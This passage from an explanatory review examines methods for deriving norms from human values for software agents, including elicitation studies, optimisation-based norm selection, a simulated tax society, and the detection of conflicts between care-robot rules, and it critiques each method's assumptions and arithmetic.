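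A margin doesn't help with values that people refuse to trade. Someone may think that no amount of saved time justifies a serious risk to life, but with fixed numbers, enough punctuality always outweighs a given loss of safety. Van de Poel's distinction between values to promote and values to respect suggests that the agent could first rule out options that cross a limit, and then add up the scores of the rest.

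Assuming a single scale seems harmless for umbrellas and sunglasses. It is harder to accept for deciding whether to call the user's doctor about forgotten medicine, which Tielman and colleagues would also like agents to do. They want the agent to call only if the medicine was absolutely crucial, but on a single scale a call could also become obligatory because it gained slightly more for health than it lost for privacy.

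### Situations that affect each other

The program adds the weights of all the situations that hold, which assumes that they work independently, as Tielman and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose John's agent asks him about wind, and he answers that it makes no difference to a folded umbrella on a dry day. Wind then gets a weight of 0. On a day with both rain and wind, the sum is −1 + 3 + 0 = +2, so the agent tells him to take an umbrella, even though the wind will turn it inside out.

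A weight of −4 for wind would correct the norm but misstate the effect of wind on a dry day. The designer could instead make "rain and wind" a situation with its own weight. But ten situations form 45 pairs, and someone would have to ask John about each pair for every action and value it might affect.

The parts of an action can affect each other as well. If checking the tyres, cleaning the mirrors and fetching a map each have a small positive sum, all three become obligatory, even if together they make the driver miss an appointment. The method does not calculate a sum for necessary parts. If cycling to work requires crossing a dangerous junction, crossing it is obligatory, and the danger affects the norms only if someone has also counted it against cycling. As in Van de Poel's hen example, the method takes the activity at the top for granted.

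### Ranking the values and grading the obligations

The 2018 method does not account for how much a person cares about each value. Tielman and colleagues suggest including this through a weighted sum. In the sunglasses example, which uses invented numbers, two drivers who agree about every effect then get different norms if one gives safety a weight of 0.8 and punctuality 0.2, and the other does the reverse.

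| Situation | Safety first | Norm | Punctuality first | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +0.6 | must | −0.6 | must not |
| Bright sun | +3.8 | must | +0.2 | must |
| Running late | +0.2 | must | −2.2 | must not |
| Both | +3.4 | must | −1.4 | must not |

The driver who puts safety first needs only one norm about sunglasses, which is to always take them. Weighting also requires each context weight to belong to a particular value, so the printed formula could not support weighting.

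No permissions remain in this table. A permission requires a sum of exactly zero, which seldom happens once the numbers have decimals, so almost every action becomes either obligatory or forbidden. The program keeps only the sign, so a sum of +0.2 produces the same obligation as a sum of +3.8. "Obligation" is a very strong word for an action that does slightly more good than harm. The method has no category for actions that would be good to do but are not required.

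Tielman and colleagues notice part of this problem. A driver who ignores the norm against fetching sunglasses might be a minute late, while one who ignores the norm to fetch the car keys will not arrive at all, yet both norms look equally strong. They propose adding sanctions or ranking norms by how much they promote or demote values. An easy first step would be to store the sum with each norm, so that the agent could insist on some norms and only suggest others.

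### Getting the numbers from people

Neither version of the method came with a user test. Later studies have concentrated on obtaining the inputs. In *Misalignment in Semantic User Model Elicitation via Conversational Agents*, Berka, Balata and colleagues (2022) explain that they ask people directly because those who need support don't already act in line with their values, so an agent can't learn those values from behaviour alone.

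Berka and colleagues' program talked to visually impaired people about how they travel and built a tree from the answers. The seven people in the first study had trouble with the word "value". One answer listed a friend's presence as a value that swimming promotes, when the person probably meant that a friend's presence makes swimming better. In the second study, the researchers offered eight people a list of seven values, including safety, independence and comfort. Usability rose from 38 to 60 out of 100, although the program still misheard words, and some of those errors ended up in the trees. The program asked how important each value was, from 1 to 10, which is the ranking that the 2018 method lacks. It also recorded whether a route promoted or demoted a value, but not how strongly.

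Moonen and Tielman (2020), in *Linking actions to value categories*, tried to shorten the list of values people choose from for each action. Seven researchers picked, for each of 40 actions, the three of ten broad value categories most likely to lie behind it. They agreed strongly that security lies behind protecting one's belongings, but agreed much less on the values behind spending time with friends. In an online experiment with 135 people, some chose from the full list and others from the short lists. Those with short lists answered faster and found the survey easier, and the two groups were about equally likely to feel that an answer was missing.

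Short lists can still omit a relevant value. For "travel", the researchers' choices left stimulation, pleasure and self-direction on the list, but security scored zero. An agent using that list could not learn that route A is safer than route B, which is the point of the route example. People may not notice that a value is missing if they haven't seen it, and Moonen and Tielman acknowledge that they could not compare what the same person would choose from both lists. Their method also produces categories, not numbers.

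Voorneveld (2023), in *The Accuracy of an Audio Interface Designed for Value Elicitation*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, collected the numbers by asking fifteen people spoken questions about four choices, such as whether to drink water or something sweeter. They answered on a scale from "very negative" (−10) to "very positive" (+10) in steps of 5, first in general and then for a particular situation. The difference between the two answers became the context weight. For example, if drinking water is slightly enjoyable in general (+5) but very unpleasant at a party (−10), the party has a weight of −15 for enjoyment. Each weight applies to one value, as the method requires, but the procedure covers one situation at a time, so it can't reveal interactions like the one between rain and wind.

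The participants then saw their trees and could correct them. On average they changed 3.6 of the 56 numbers, and six people changed none. The small number of corrections is encouraging, but some ratings depended on whether people compared the options with each other. When two restaurant meals cost about the same, participants could rate both as neutral for their wealth, then realise on seeing the tree that both were expensive. Correcting this doesn't affect the choice between the meals, because both scores move together, but for an optional part, such as ordering dessert, changing a rating from 0 to −10 could turn an obligation into a prohibition.

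The way people are asked may also matter, but the evidence is inconsistent. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of User Values Elicited through a Textual Interface*, Kastelein (2023) asked similar questions in writing, and people changed about five numbers each. Kastelein also compares five interfaces from related projects, each with 15 participants. For a written version that asked people to compare options, the average is 0.8 changes per person, or 12 in total. But the four people who tried every interface, the researchers themselves, averaged 6.75 changes with that version, or 27 in total. The two totals can't both be right if they count the same thing.

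Both theses measure accuracy by changes to the numbers. How many norms change matters more for an agent, and a small correction can reverse a norm when the sum is close to zero. A better test would derive norms from people's answers and then ask those people in a real situation whether they accept the advice.

An agent also has to update the numbers as a person's life changes. *Why don't you do what you said you would?* (Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations in which an agent asks people why they did not follow their plans for a healthier life. Open questions took more time and effort than multiple-choice questions but seemed to give a more complete picture of people's reasons. *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, 2026) describes an earlier focus group in which questions about values often made people feel judged or guilty, and some found it passive-aggressive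 when the agent explicitly mentioned their values.

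## Choosing a set of norms for a society of agents

Unlike John's norm about umbrellas, which binds only John, a norm for a whole society binds people who rank their values differently. It also has to fit with the society's other norms. The parties could negotiate, as Nova does for its users. Some researchers compute the norms instead. One approach is to list candidate norms and select the best compatible subset. Another is to leave details such as a tax rate open, simulate the society, and search for the settings that best serve its values.

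### Selecting from a list

Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues (2017), in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations*, had city websites in mind where residents propose local rules. Madrid's site held more than two thousand proposals. A council can't adopt them all, because some contradict each other and some overlap. Their small example is a list of five rules for an airport border:

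| Norm | Kind | Whom it binds | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | permission | all passengers | cross the border |
| n2 | obligation | all passengers | register their passport |
| n3 | obligation | all passengers | fill in a form |
| n4 | obligation | locals | fill in a form |
| n5 | obligation | visitors | fill in a form |

Two norms can be related by exclusivity, substitutability or generalisation. Exclusive norms are incompatible. Here n1 excludes n2 and n3 because it lets passengers cross without doing anything else. Substitutable norms are interchangeable, as n2 and n3 are, since the authorities learn who is crossing under either one. One norm generalises another if it covers it, as n3 covers n4 and n5. A set of norms is sound if no two norms in it are related in any of these ways.

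The set {n1, n4} counts as sound, which is odd. If letting everyone cross freely is incompatible with making everyone fill in a form, it is surely also incompatible with making locals fill one in. The set passes because the program checks only the pairs on its list, and nobody entered this one.

*Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) turns the choice into a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Each norm i gets a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the society adopts the norm and 0 if not. Every forbidden pair becomes a constraint, such as x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, and another constraint keeps the total cost within a budget. The program maximises a weighted sum of how much of the list the chosen norms represent, how little they cost, and how well they support the society's values.

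No known algorithm solves every large problem of this kind quickly, but ordinary software works well. In the hardest settings, it took an average of about 1.6 seconds for 500 norms, 7 seconds for 1,000 and 280 seconds for 5,000. Adding values barely changed these times. Serramia and colleagues generated the lists of norms at random, so the experiment measures speed, not whether anyone would want the norms.

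### How a norm gets its score

The regulator may leave two of the society's values unranked relative to each other. The program gives each value a utility, which is a random number between 0 and 1 plus the utilities of the values directly below it. The random part prevents ties, but it also randomly gives one of two unranked values more weight than the other. Each norm has a support rate for each value, from −1 (fully demotes it) to 1 (fully promotes it). A norm's score is the sum of its support rates, each multiplied by the value's utility, and a set's score is the sum of its norms' scores.

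At the airport, the society prefers free movement to safety. Norm n1 fully promotes free movement and fully demotes safety, and the other four norms do the opposite. If both random numbers are 0.5, safety has a utility of 0.5 and free movement has a utility of 1. Norm n1 then scores 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 and each of the others scores −0.5, so the best set contains only n1.

Serramia and colleagues report a different answer, n1 together with n4 or n5. That answer is right only if the program ignores demotion, so that n4 adds 0.5 for safety and loses nothing for free movement. The printed objective also has an error. To put value support on the same scale as cost, it divides the support by the total score of all the candidate norms, which here is 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = −1.5. Dividing by a negative number reverses the order, so a program that followed the formula would adopt n2 with n4 or n5, the norms that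 serve the less preferred value. Dividing by the sum of the scores' absolute values would avoid this.

### Many minor gains against one major gain

Because the scores add up, many norms that serve a minor value can beat one norm that serves the most important value. Suppose a regulator can afford either one expensive norm that fully promotes the top value, for a utility of 1, or three cheap norms that fully promote the second value, for a utility of 0.5 each. The cheap norms score 1.5 together, so the program adopts them. Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) make this objection to the approach in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*.

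The result may not be wrong, since someone who ranks safety above comfort need not think that the smallest gain in safety justifies any loss of comfort, however large. A better reason for concern is that the result depends on how people have divided up the norms. Requiring locals to fill in a form and requiring visitors to do so amounts to requiring it of everyone, yet as two norms they would score twice as much as n3. The 2018 program prevents this with a constraint against adopting all the special cases of a general norm at once. The group's 2023 version has no such constraint, so a regulator could double the weight of a rule by splitting it in two.

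According to Riad and colleagues, other work selects norms qualitatively, ranking sets of norms by the society's preferences over values. This avoids adding scores. But if such a ranking always put the top value first, it would have the opposite problem, because a trivial gain for that value would outweigh any gain for the others.

### Deriving the promotion numbers

In the 2018 method, someone enters the support rates. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, object that these numbers are given without further justification. With this method, a regulator could rate both requiring a form and banning it as fully promoting safety.

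Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, derive the numbers from judgements about actions. For each value, someone rates how good it is to perform an action and how good it is to skip it, both from −1 to 1. The two ratings can't both be positive or both be negative. A promotion function then computes how far a norm promotes the value:

- obligation: (perform − skip) / 2
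- permission: the obligation's number multiplied by a fraction between 0 and 1, which the regulator chooses
- prohibition: the obligation's number with the opposite sign

With this function, an obligation and a prohibition on the same action can never both promote the same value. A permission always affects a value in the same direction as the obligation, though its effect may be smaller.

The example is a game in which agents walk past rubbish. There are three candidate norms: agents may kick rubbish out of their way, they must clean up rubbish in their way, or they must clean up all the rubbish they see. No two can hold together. The values are civility and timeliness, with civility preferred. The least preferred value gets a relevance of 1, and each higher value gets 1 more than the sum of those below it, so civility gets 2. The regulator sets the fraction for permissions to 1.

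| Norm | Civility: perform, skip | Promotion | Timeliness: perform, skip | Promotion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| may kick it aside | −1, 1 | −1 | 1, −1 | +1 | −1 |
| must clean up what is in the way | 0.8, 0 | +0.4 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| must clean up everything in sight | 1, 0 | +0.5 | −1, 1 | −1 | 0 |

The score in the second row, for example, is 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.3. The program maximises −x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0x₃ while setting at most one variable to 1, so it selects the obligation to clean up rubbish that is in the way.

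This answer depends on a number that the ranking does not supply. Serramia and colleagues say that there is no universal way to turn a ranking into relevance, and they require only that a more preferred value gets a higher number. Suppose timeliness stays at 1 and civility gets different numbers, all of them above 1:

| Relevance of civility | May kick | Must clean what is in the way | Must clean everything | Result |
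|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | −0.2 | −0.02 | −0.4 | no norm |
| 2 | −1 | +0.3 | 0 | clean what is in the way |
| 6 | −5 | +1.9 | +2 | clean everything |

All three rows respect the same ranking, so a regulator who asks citizens only which value they put first doesn't have enough information to choose between them.

The promotion function also favours obligations over permissions. Cleaning up a stranger's rubbish is good to do, but the example rates skipping it as neutral, since the rubbish isn't the agent's. Serramia and colleagues themselves summarise the ethics literature as supporting a permission when an action is good to perform, and an obligation when it is also bad to skip. By that standard, civility supports a permission to clean up. Yet the function gives the obligation 0.4 and could never give a permission more. As in Tielman and colleagues' method, a kind but optional action easily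 becomes a duty.

### Norms from a survey

Serramia and colleagues tried the method on answers from the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey. They considered whether Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic should permit or prohibit justified divorce and adoption by homosexual couples. The two values were religion and permissiveness. They set the relevance of religion to the share of respondents who considered religion important, and the relevance of permissiveness to the remaining share. They took religious respondents' answers to a question about each topic as the judgment of the action under religion, and the other respondents' answers as the judgment under permissiveness.

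| Country | Religious share | Adoption: religious | Adoption: others | Score for permitting adoption | Score for permitting divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 31% | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Albania | 72% | −0.64 | −0.58 | −0.62 | −0.29 |
| Czech Republic | 22% | −0.09 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

The program therefore permits both in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibits both in Albania. Serramia and colleagues conclude that how a society interprets its values matters as well as how it ranks them. For example, religion counts in favour of adoption in Sweden and against it in Albania.

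But the values don't affect the result of this calculation. Each score combines the average answers of religious people and of the others, weighted by group size, so it equals the average answer of everybody. The program permits adoption wherever that average lies above the middle of the scale. The survey question was about whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, not about adoption.

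Averaging also gives minorities no protection. The Albanian result would prohibit some couples from adopting because most people think poorly of them as parents. Van de Poel distinguishes what people find important from what they have reason to value. The method leaves whoever draws up the list of values and norms to make that distinction. Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is inherently utilitarian and that it may be impossible to quantify how good norms are for values.

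### Judging norms by what happens under them

A regulator can wrongly believe that a norm promotes equality. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) defines alignment so that such beliefs can be checked. It treats a value as a preference between states of the world, so someone who values equality prefers a state in which wealth is more evenly spread. A norm is aligned with a value if it moves the world towards the states that value favours.

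Montes and Sierra (2020), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, give the formula in a form that a computer can estimate. A path is a sequence of states, each following from the one before under the norms in force. The program samples x paths of l steps each and computes:

`alignment = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over all steps of all paths) / (x × l)`

Prf(s, s′) is a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how much better the state after a step, s′, is than the state before it, s. Alignment is the average improvement per step.

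They try it on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 6 points, and if both defect, each earns 3. If only one defects, that player earns 9 and the other nothing. They score equality at each step as 1 − 2g/s, where g is the gap between the players' total earnings and s is the sum of those earnings, so the score depends only on the state after the step.

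If both players always cooperate, every step scores 1 and the alignment is 1. The alignment is also 1 if both always defect, although they earn half as much. If one always defects and the other always cooperates, it is −1. The rules of the game are the same in all three cases, so the alignment depends on the players' behaviour as well as the rules. Anyone who reports a norm's alignment has therefore assumed something about how the players will act.

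### A simulated tax society

*Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2021) uses this idea to find norms. The designer writes norms with adjustable parameters and defines a formula for each value, and a search program finds the parameters that give the highest alignment. Montes and Sierra's 2022 paper extends the method, and both papers use the same toy society.

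The society has 200 agents, whose starting wealth is a random amount between 0 and 100. Ten of them are evaders, who always try not to pay tax. At each step the program sorts the agents by wealth into five groups of 40 and applies four norms:

- n1 sets the share of its wealth that each group pays in tax;
- n2 sets the share of the common fund that each group gets back, after the fund has grown by 5%;
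- n3 sets the probability of catching an evader, up to one half;
- n4 sets the fine that a caught evader pays on top of the tax.

This makes twelve numbers to choose. For this society Montes and Sierra score only the last state of each path and ignore the steps in between:

`alignment of norms N with value v = expected value of f_v(final state under N)`

The function f_v scores how well a state satisfies the value v, on a scale from −1 to 1. For equality the score is 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same wealth. For fairness it is 2p − 1, where p is the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest group. To score both values together, Montes and Sierra multiply the two scores, and make the product negative if both scores are negative. Scoring only the final state is simple, but a path on which most people spend nine steps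 in poverty and recover in the tenth gets the highest score. Montes and Sierra mention averaging over all the states, or taking the worst, as alternatives.

The search uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with 100 random settings, simulates 500 paths of ten steps for each, lets the better settings combine to produce new ones, and repeats. It found these:

| Goal | Tax, poorest to richest group (%) | Share of fund, poorest to richest (%) | Chance of catching evaders | Fine | Alignment |
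|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27 | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13 | 44% | 61% | 0.95 |
| Fairness | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66 | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9 | 45% | 56% | 0.93 |
| Both | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59 | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10 | 31% | 77% | 0.66 |

An alignment of 0.95 with equality corresponds to a Gini index of 0.025, down from about 0.33 at the start. Inequality falls because everyone pays a similar share, so the rich pay more, and the groups get back roughly similar amounts.

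The fairness norms tax the two richest groups heavily, because evaders who escape detection end up there, and send much of the money to the middle. The poorest group pays almost nothing and gets almost nothing, so an evader who falls into it stays there. This puts about 96% of the evaders in the poorest group. But that group has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 honest taxpayers are stuck there too. Few people would call this fair, but the formula counts only evaders, so the search did not penalise it. Montes and Sierra recognise that these norms impoverish law-abiding citizens.

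The settings are also less exact than the word "optimal" suggests. The search stops once a setting scores above 0.9, as the ones scoring 0.95 and 0.93 did. Other settings may do as well or better, so we can't infer much from the difference between a 35% tax and a 27% tax.

### The Shapley value of a norm

A regulator may want to know which of the four norms produces the result. Switching off one norm at a time can mislead, because the norms depend on each other. A fine does nothing unless somebody catches the evaders. Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value, which game theorists developed to divide a team's earnings among its members. Here the team is the set of norms N, and its earnings are the alignment:

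`φᵢ = Σ over N′ ⊆ N without nᵢ of [ |N′|! (|N| − |N′| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ Algn(N′ + nᵢ) − Algn(N′) ]`

In words, one adds the norms one at a time, notes how much the alignment rises when norm i joins, and averages that rise over all 24 possible orders of the four norms. The program needs a number for every parameter, so Montes and Sierra replace a missing norm with a baseline: no tax, equal shares of the fund, no chance of catching evaders and no fine. With all four norms at the baseline, nobody's wealth changes.

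| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1, tax | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| n2, redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| n3, catching evaders | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| n4, fines | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The shares in each column should add up to the improvement over the baseline. They do for equality, where the alignment rises from 0.34 to 0.95 and the four shares total 0.61, and for fairness, where they total 1.52. For both values together, the shares total 0.83 but the improvement is 0.88, a larger gap than rounding explains.

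For equality, collecting taxes contributes nearly all of the alignment and the fine contributes 0.01, so the 61% fine in the equality setting is close to arbitrary. For both values together, taxation contributes exactly zero, but the regulator can't necessarily drop it. Montes and Sierra prove that a norm with zero contribution is irrelevant if adding a norm to a set never lowers the alignment. They found that this condition fails for both values together, so taxation may help in some combinations and do harm in others.

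### Whether the values are compatible

The same simulation can measure how a set of norms chosen for one value affects another. Montes and Sierra call a group of values compatible to degree d under a set of norms if the norms' alignment with each value is at least d. A low degree may mean that the norms neglect one of the values. They also searched for the norms that make this degree as high as possible.

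| Norms chosen for | Alignment with equality | Alignment with fairness | Degree of compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Both, by multiplying | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Highest compatibility | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Norms that punish evaders also narrow the gap between rich and poor, but norms that make people equal let some evaders become the richest agents in the society. Chhogyal and colleagues ask whether two values conflict in every possible situation. The answer here is about one set of norms in one society, which is more useful to somebody choosing a tax rate.

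Moving from the third row to the fourth gains 0.03 for equality and loses 0.14 for fairness. After the computation, the regulator still has to decide whether the worse-served value matters most, and the two ways of combining values are based on different answers to that question.

### What a toy society can show

Montes and Sierra say their model isn't a reliable picture of real tax policy, and several of its assumptions are unrealistic. Honest agents pay 72% of their wealth at every step and never protest, hide money or move away. Nobody works, so high taxes can't discourage work. Since the common fund grows by 5% and all of it goes back to the agents, higher taxes make the society richer. Evaders don't respond to the risk of being caught.

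The result depends on these assumptions. If honest agents began to evade once the tax passed 50%, the fairness norms might turn most of the upper groups into evaders. The formula for fairness would then stop making sense, because more than 40 evaders can't all fit into the poorest group. Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to depend on how agents reason and on the mix of agents, but they kept ten unthinking evaders throughout.

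The simulation can still test whether a formula captures what its author meant. What happens to the honest poor is hard to foresee from the definition of fairness but obvious in the simulated outcome. A designer who saw it could add a term for honest agents and search again. The simulation can also refute a general claim, such as that norms which serve equality will always treat evaders harshly. It can't show that a 45% chance of catching evaders is a good policy anywhere else, which would require evidence about how real people respond.

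Selecting norms from a list avoids simulation, but it makes a similar assumption. A promotion score for an obligation to clean up rubbish doesn't account for agents who take another street to avoid the rubbish.

### Groups with different values

In the tax society, one outside authority defines fairness for everyone. Riad and colleagues instead give each group of agents its own values, and the regulator has values too. The search treats each value as a separate goal, with equal priority. The values never change, and the regulator knows all of them.

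When there are several goals, usually no single setting is best for all of them. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one, and evolutionary algorithms search for settings that nothing dominates. Riad and colleagues ran four such algorithms on versions of the tax society with two and five values. The choice of algorithm affected the solution, so relying on only one is risky. Someone also has to choose among the undominated settings. The equality norms in the table above would be among them if no other setting were as equal, even though they reward evaders.

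Researchers usually avoided this choice by combining people's rankings into one, but a single ranking may represent nobody. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a ranking for each group of like-minded people, using a program that finds the groups automatically.

As in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, the program learns from people's comparisons, here between pairs of behaviours, such as two car journeys. People compare each pair both overall and for each value. From the comparisons for each value, the program learns one shared way to score behaviour for safety, another for comfort and so on. From the overall comparisons, it learns a set of weights for each group and assigns each person to the group whose weights fit best. It looks for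 groups that represent their members well and differ clearly from each other. As it learns, it also tries out behaviours and asks people about them.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated people in two small worlds. In the first, firefighters balance professional practice against saving lives at all costs. The 15 people had five different sets of weights, and the program found four or five groups. The groups' weights predicted 97% of people's overall choices in new comparisons, compared with 92% for an existing method. In the second, a car balances reaching its destination, safety and comfort. The 28 people had 14 sets of weights, and the program found between four and six groups and predicted 91% of choices. It learned the meaning of comfort less well, agreeing with people's comparisons of comfort in only 75% of cases.

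Real people would be harder to model than the simulated ones, who all shared one definition of each value. Each simulated person also supplied 200 comparisons per value and 200 overall, or 800 for the car, and the researchers kept half of these for testing. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that members of a society nearly agree on what their values mean but disagree about how important each one is. They give medicine as an example where this holds. The survey answers about religion in Sweden and Albania suggest that the assumption fails between countries, and it may also fail within a country.

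The program produces a way of behaving for each group, not a set of norms. That works for a car that carries one passenger at a time, since it can drive according to the passenger's group, but it doesn't determine what the speed limit should be on a road that all the groups share.

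## Finding and resolving conflicts between norms

A regulator who selects norms from a list can leave out one that contradicts another, but an agent that serves a family or a patient usually gets its norms one at a time, often from different values. Suppose a child's app must share her location with her father when she is at the park, for safety, and must not share it between three and five o'clock, for privacy and independence. If she is at the park at four o'clock, the app can't comply with both norms. Neither norm is a mistake, but nobody considered what the app should do when she is at the park during those hours.

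Santos and colleagues describe a strict test, under which two norms conflict only if an agent couldn't comply with both at once. An obligation and a prohibition on the same action conflict under this test, but a permission and a prohibition don't, because the agent can comply with both by not using the permission. Santos and colleagues still count permission-prohibition pairs among the most common conflicts. This seems right, because the prohibition takes away what the permission allowed.

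### Direct, indirect and intersecting conflicts

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, sort conflicts by the relation between the behaviours that the two norms govern. Their examples are instructions from a sister who is cooking.

| Type | Relation between the behaviours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | They are the same | You must help cook on Monday; you must not help cook in the morning |
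| Indirect | One is a special case of the other | You must not cook vegetables on Monday; you must help cook vegetables in the morning |
| Intersecting | They overlap, but neither includes the other | You must not cook vegetables on Monday; helping cook in the morning is optional |

In each example, the norms conflict only on Monday morning, when both apply. A program can find a direct conflict by comparing the parts of the two norms. To find an indirect one, it also needs the information that helping to cook vegetables is a way of cooking vegetables.

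These types cover only norms that give the same behaviour different labels, so they leave out conflicts between two obligations. The master's dissertation *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) describes a shop worker who must answer the phone immediately and also serve customers at the till from ten to eleven. If the phone rings at half past ten, the worker will violate one of the obligations.

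### Three tie-breakers

Many agent systems borrow their tie-breakers from lawyers:

- the more specific norm prevails (lex specialis);
- the more recent norm prevails (lex posterior);
- the norm from the higher authority prevails (lex superior).

Joyce repeats an example from the philosopher John Horty, in which one rule forbids eating with one's fingers and another requires it for asparagus. Nobody knows who made these rules or when, so only specificity can resolve the conflict.

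The tie-breakers can also give conflicting results. If a school bans phones from today, but a parent's older rule requires the child's phone to report her arrival at the school gate, the school's rule wins on recency and the parent's on specificity. A designer then has to rank the tie-breakers, though some systems instead limit when each one applies. One that Santos and colleagues describe uses recency only between norms from the same authority, and specificity only between norms from the same organisation.

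Rewriting a norm can also resolve a conflict. In an example from the survey, an agent must not deploy an amount from 5 up to 10 but must deploy an amount between 8 and 10. Limiting the prohibition to amounts from 5 to 8 ends the conflict and keeps most of both norms. Olson and colleagues object that a long chain of such edits is hard to maintain.

They also argue that specificity is a "red herring". Someone who must cook on Monday can do so without cooking vegetables, so a ban on cooking vegetables doesn't conflict with the obligation. On their analysis, the more specific norm seems to take precedence only in cases like this one, where the norms don't actually conflict. In a true conflict, the later statement takes precedence.

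Letting later norms override earlier ones works well for a sister who changes her mind in the kitchen, but less well for a book of manners, where the order of the rules means nothing. If the ban on eating with one's fingers appeared after the asparagus rule, their calculus would forbid eating asparagus that way. The norms that Tielman and colleagues calculate for John have no meaningful order either, so his agent needs lex specialis, which gives priority to the more specific norm.

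### The fall and the smoke alarm

Two of the care robot's rules conflict when a person who has fallen refuses help and a fire breaks out. Rule R2 requires the robot to call emergency support within 2 minutes of a smoke alarm. Rule R3 forbids a call for several minutes after a fall if the person does not assent. Calinescu and colleagues list this ban as 4 minutes in their table of rules but as 3 minutes in the text explaining the conflict.

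Suppose the person falls at minute 0, and the alarm goes off at minute *a*. If the ban lasts *b* minutes, R3 forbids a call until minute *b*, and R2 requires one by minute *a* + 2. The robot cannot obey both if

`a + 2 ≤ b`, or equivalently `a ≤ b − 2`.

| Length of the ban | Where it appears | Alarms after the fall that cause a clash |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | table of rules | up to 2 minutes after |
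| 3 minutes | explanation of the conflict | up to 1 minute after |
| 1 minute | revised rule | none |

Calinescu and colleagues write that R3 blocks the call if the alarm goes off within three minutes of the fall, but this claim is wrong for either length of the ban. With the 4-minute ban, if the alarm goes off two and a half minutes after the fall, the robot can wait for the ban to end and still have half a minute to call.

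They shorten the ban to one minute. This removes the clash when the alarm follows the fall, but a clash remains possible when the alarm comes first. Suppose the robot has not yet called 90 seconds after the alarm, and the person then falls and refuses help. The robot must call within 30 seconds but is banned from calling for one minute. A robot that always calls immediately avoids this, but R2 allows it to wait up to two minutes.

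A better repair is to lift the ban whenever the smoke alarm has gone off. Calinescu and colleagues describe this priority when they explain how the rules would work as checks on the running robot. It would have let the ban stay at 4 minutes, protecting the person's refusal for longer. But their description also has the robot withhold the call unless the person assents, and it omits the exception for unresponsive people that they had added to R3. A robot programmed this way would again fail to make the call for someone who has passed out.

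### Checking pairs and checking the whole set

Software can find the clash between R2 and R3 by comparing the two rules. One toolkit translates rules into a formal language for timed processes, and a program called a model checker then searches for pairs of rules that an agent cannot always obey together. The model checker also finds pairs in which obeying one rule always means obeying the other. All the detection methods in the survey by Santos and colleagues likewise handle only two norms at a time.

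Some conflicts arise only when three norms apply together. Suppose an app must message the mother or the father when their child arrives at school, must not message the mother during meetings, and must not message the father while he is driving. Any two of these norms are compatible, but if the child arrives while the mother is in a meeting and the father is driving, the app cannot comply with all three.

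Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) check all the rules together in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*. Their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, translates the rules into logical formulas, and a solver searches for a timeline of events that satisfies them. Different searches reveal different problems. The paper's examples are rules for a robot that helps people dress.

| Problem | What the solver searches for | Example |
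|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | A timeline that breaks this rule and obeys all the others. If there is none, the rule adds nothing. | The robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request. It must also signal at once when it gets the request, and open them within 20 minutes of signalling. |
| Conflict | A situation in which the rule applies and every continuation breaks some rule. | One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and another forbids it for 40 minutes. |
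| Over-restrictiveness | A timeline that obeys the rules and contains something the robot should be able to do. If there is none, the rules are too strict. | The robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of calling, so it can't stay with the person for 30 minutes. |
| Insufficiency | A timeline that obeys the rules and contains something undesirable. If there is one, the rules are too weak. | The curtain rule allows behaviour that the team has listed as a privacy concern. |

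Comparing pairs would miss the redundancy in the first row, because the 30-minute rule follows only from the other two rules together.

The insufficiency example contains an error that the solver can't catch. The formula for the privacy concern describes a request from a user who is *not* underdressed. Feng and colleagues use the same formula elsewhere as an example of desirable behaviour. The solver correctly reports that the rules allow this request. A team therefore has to check its list of concerns as carefully as its rules.

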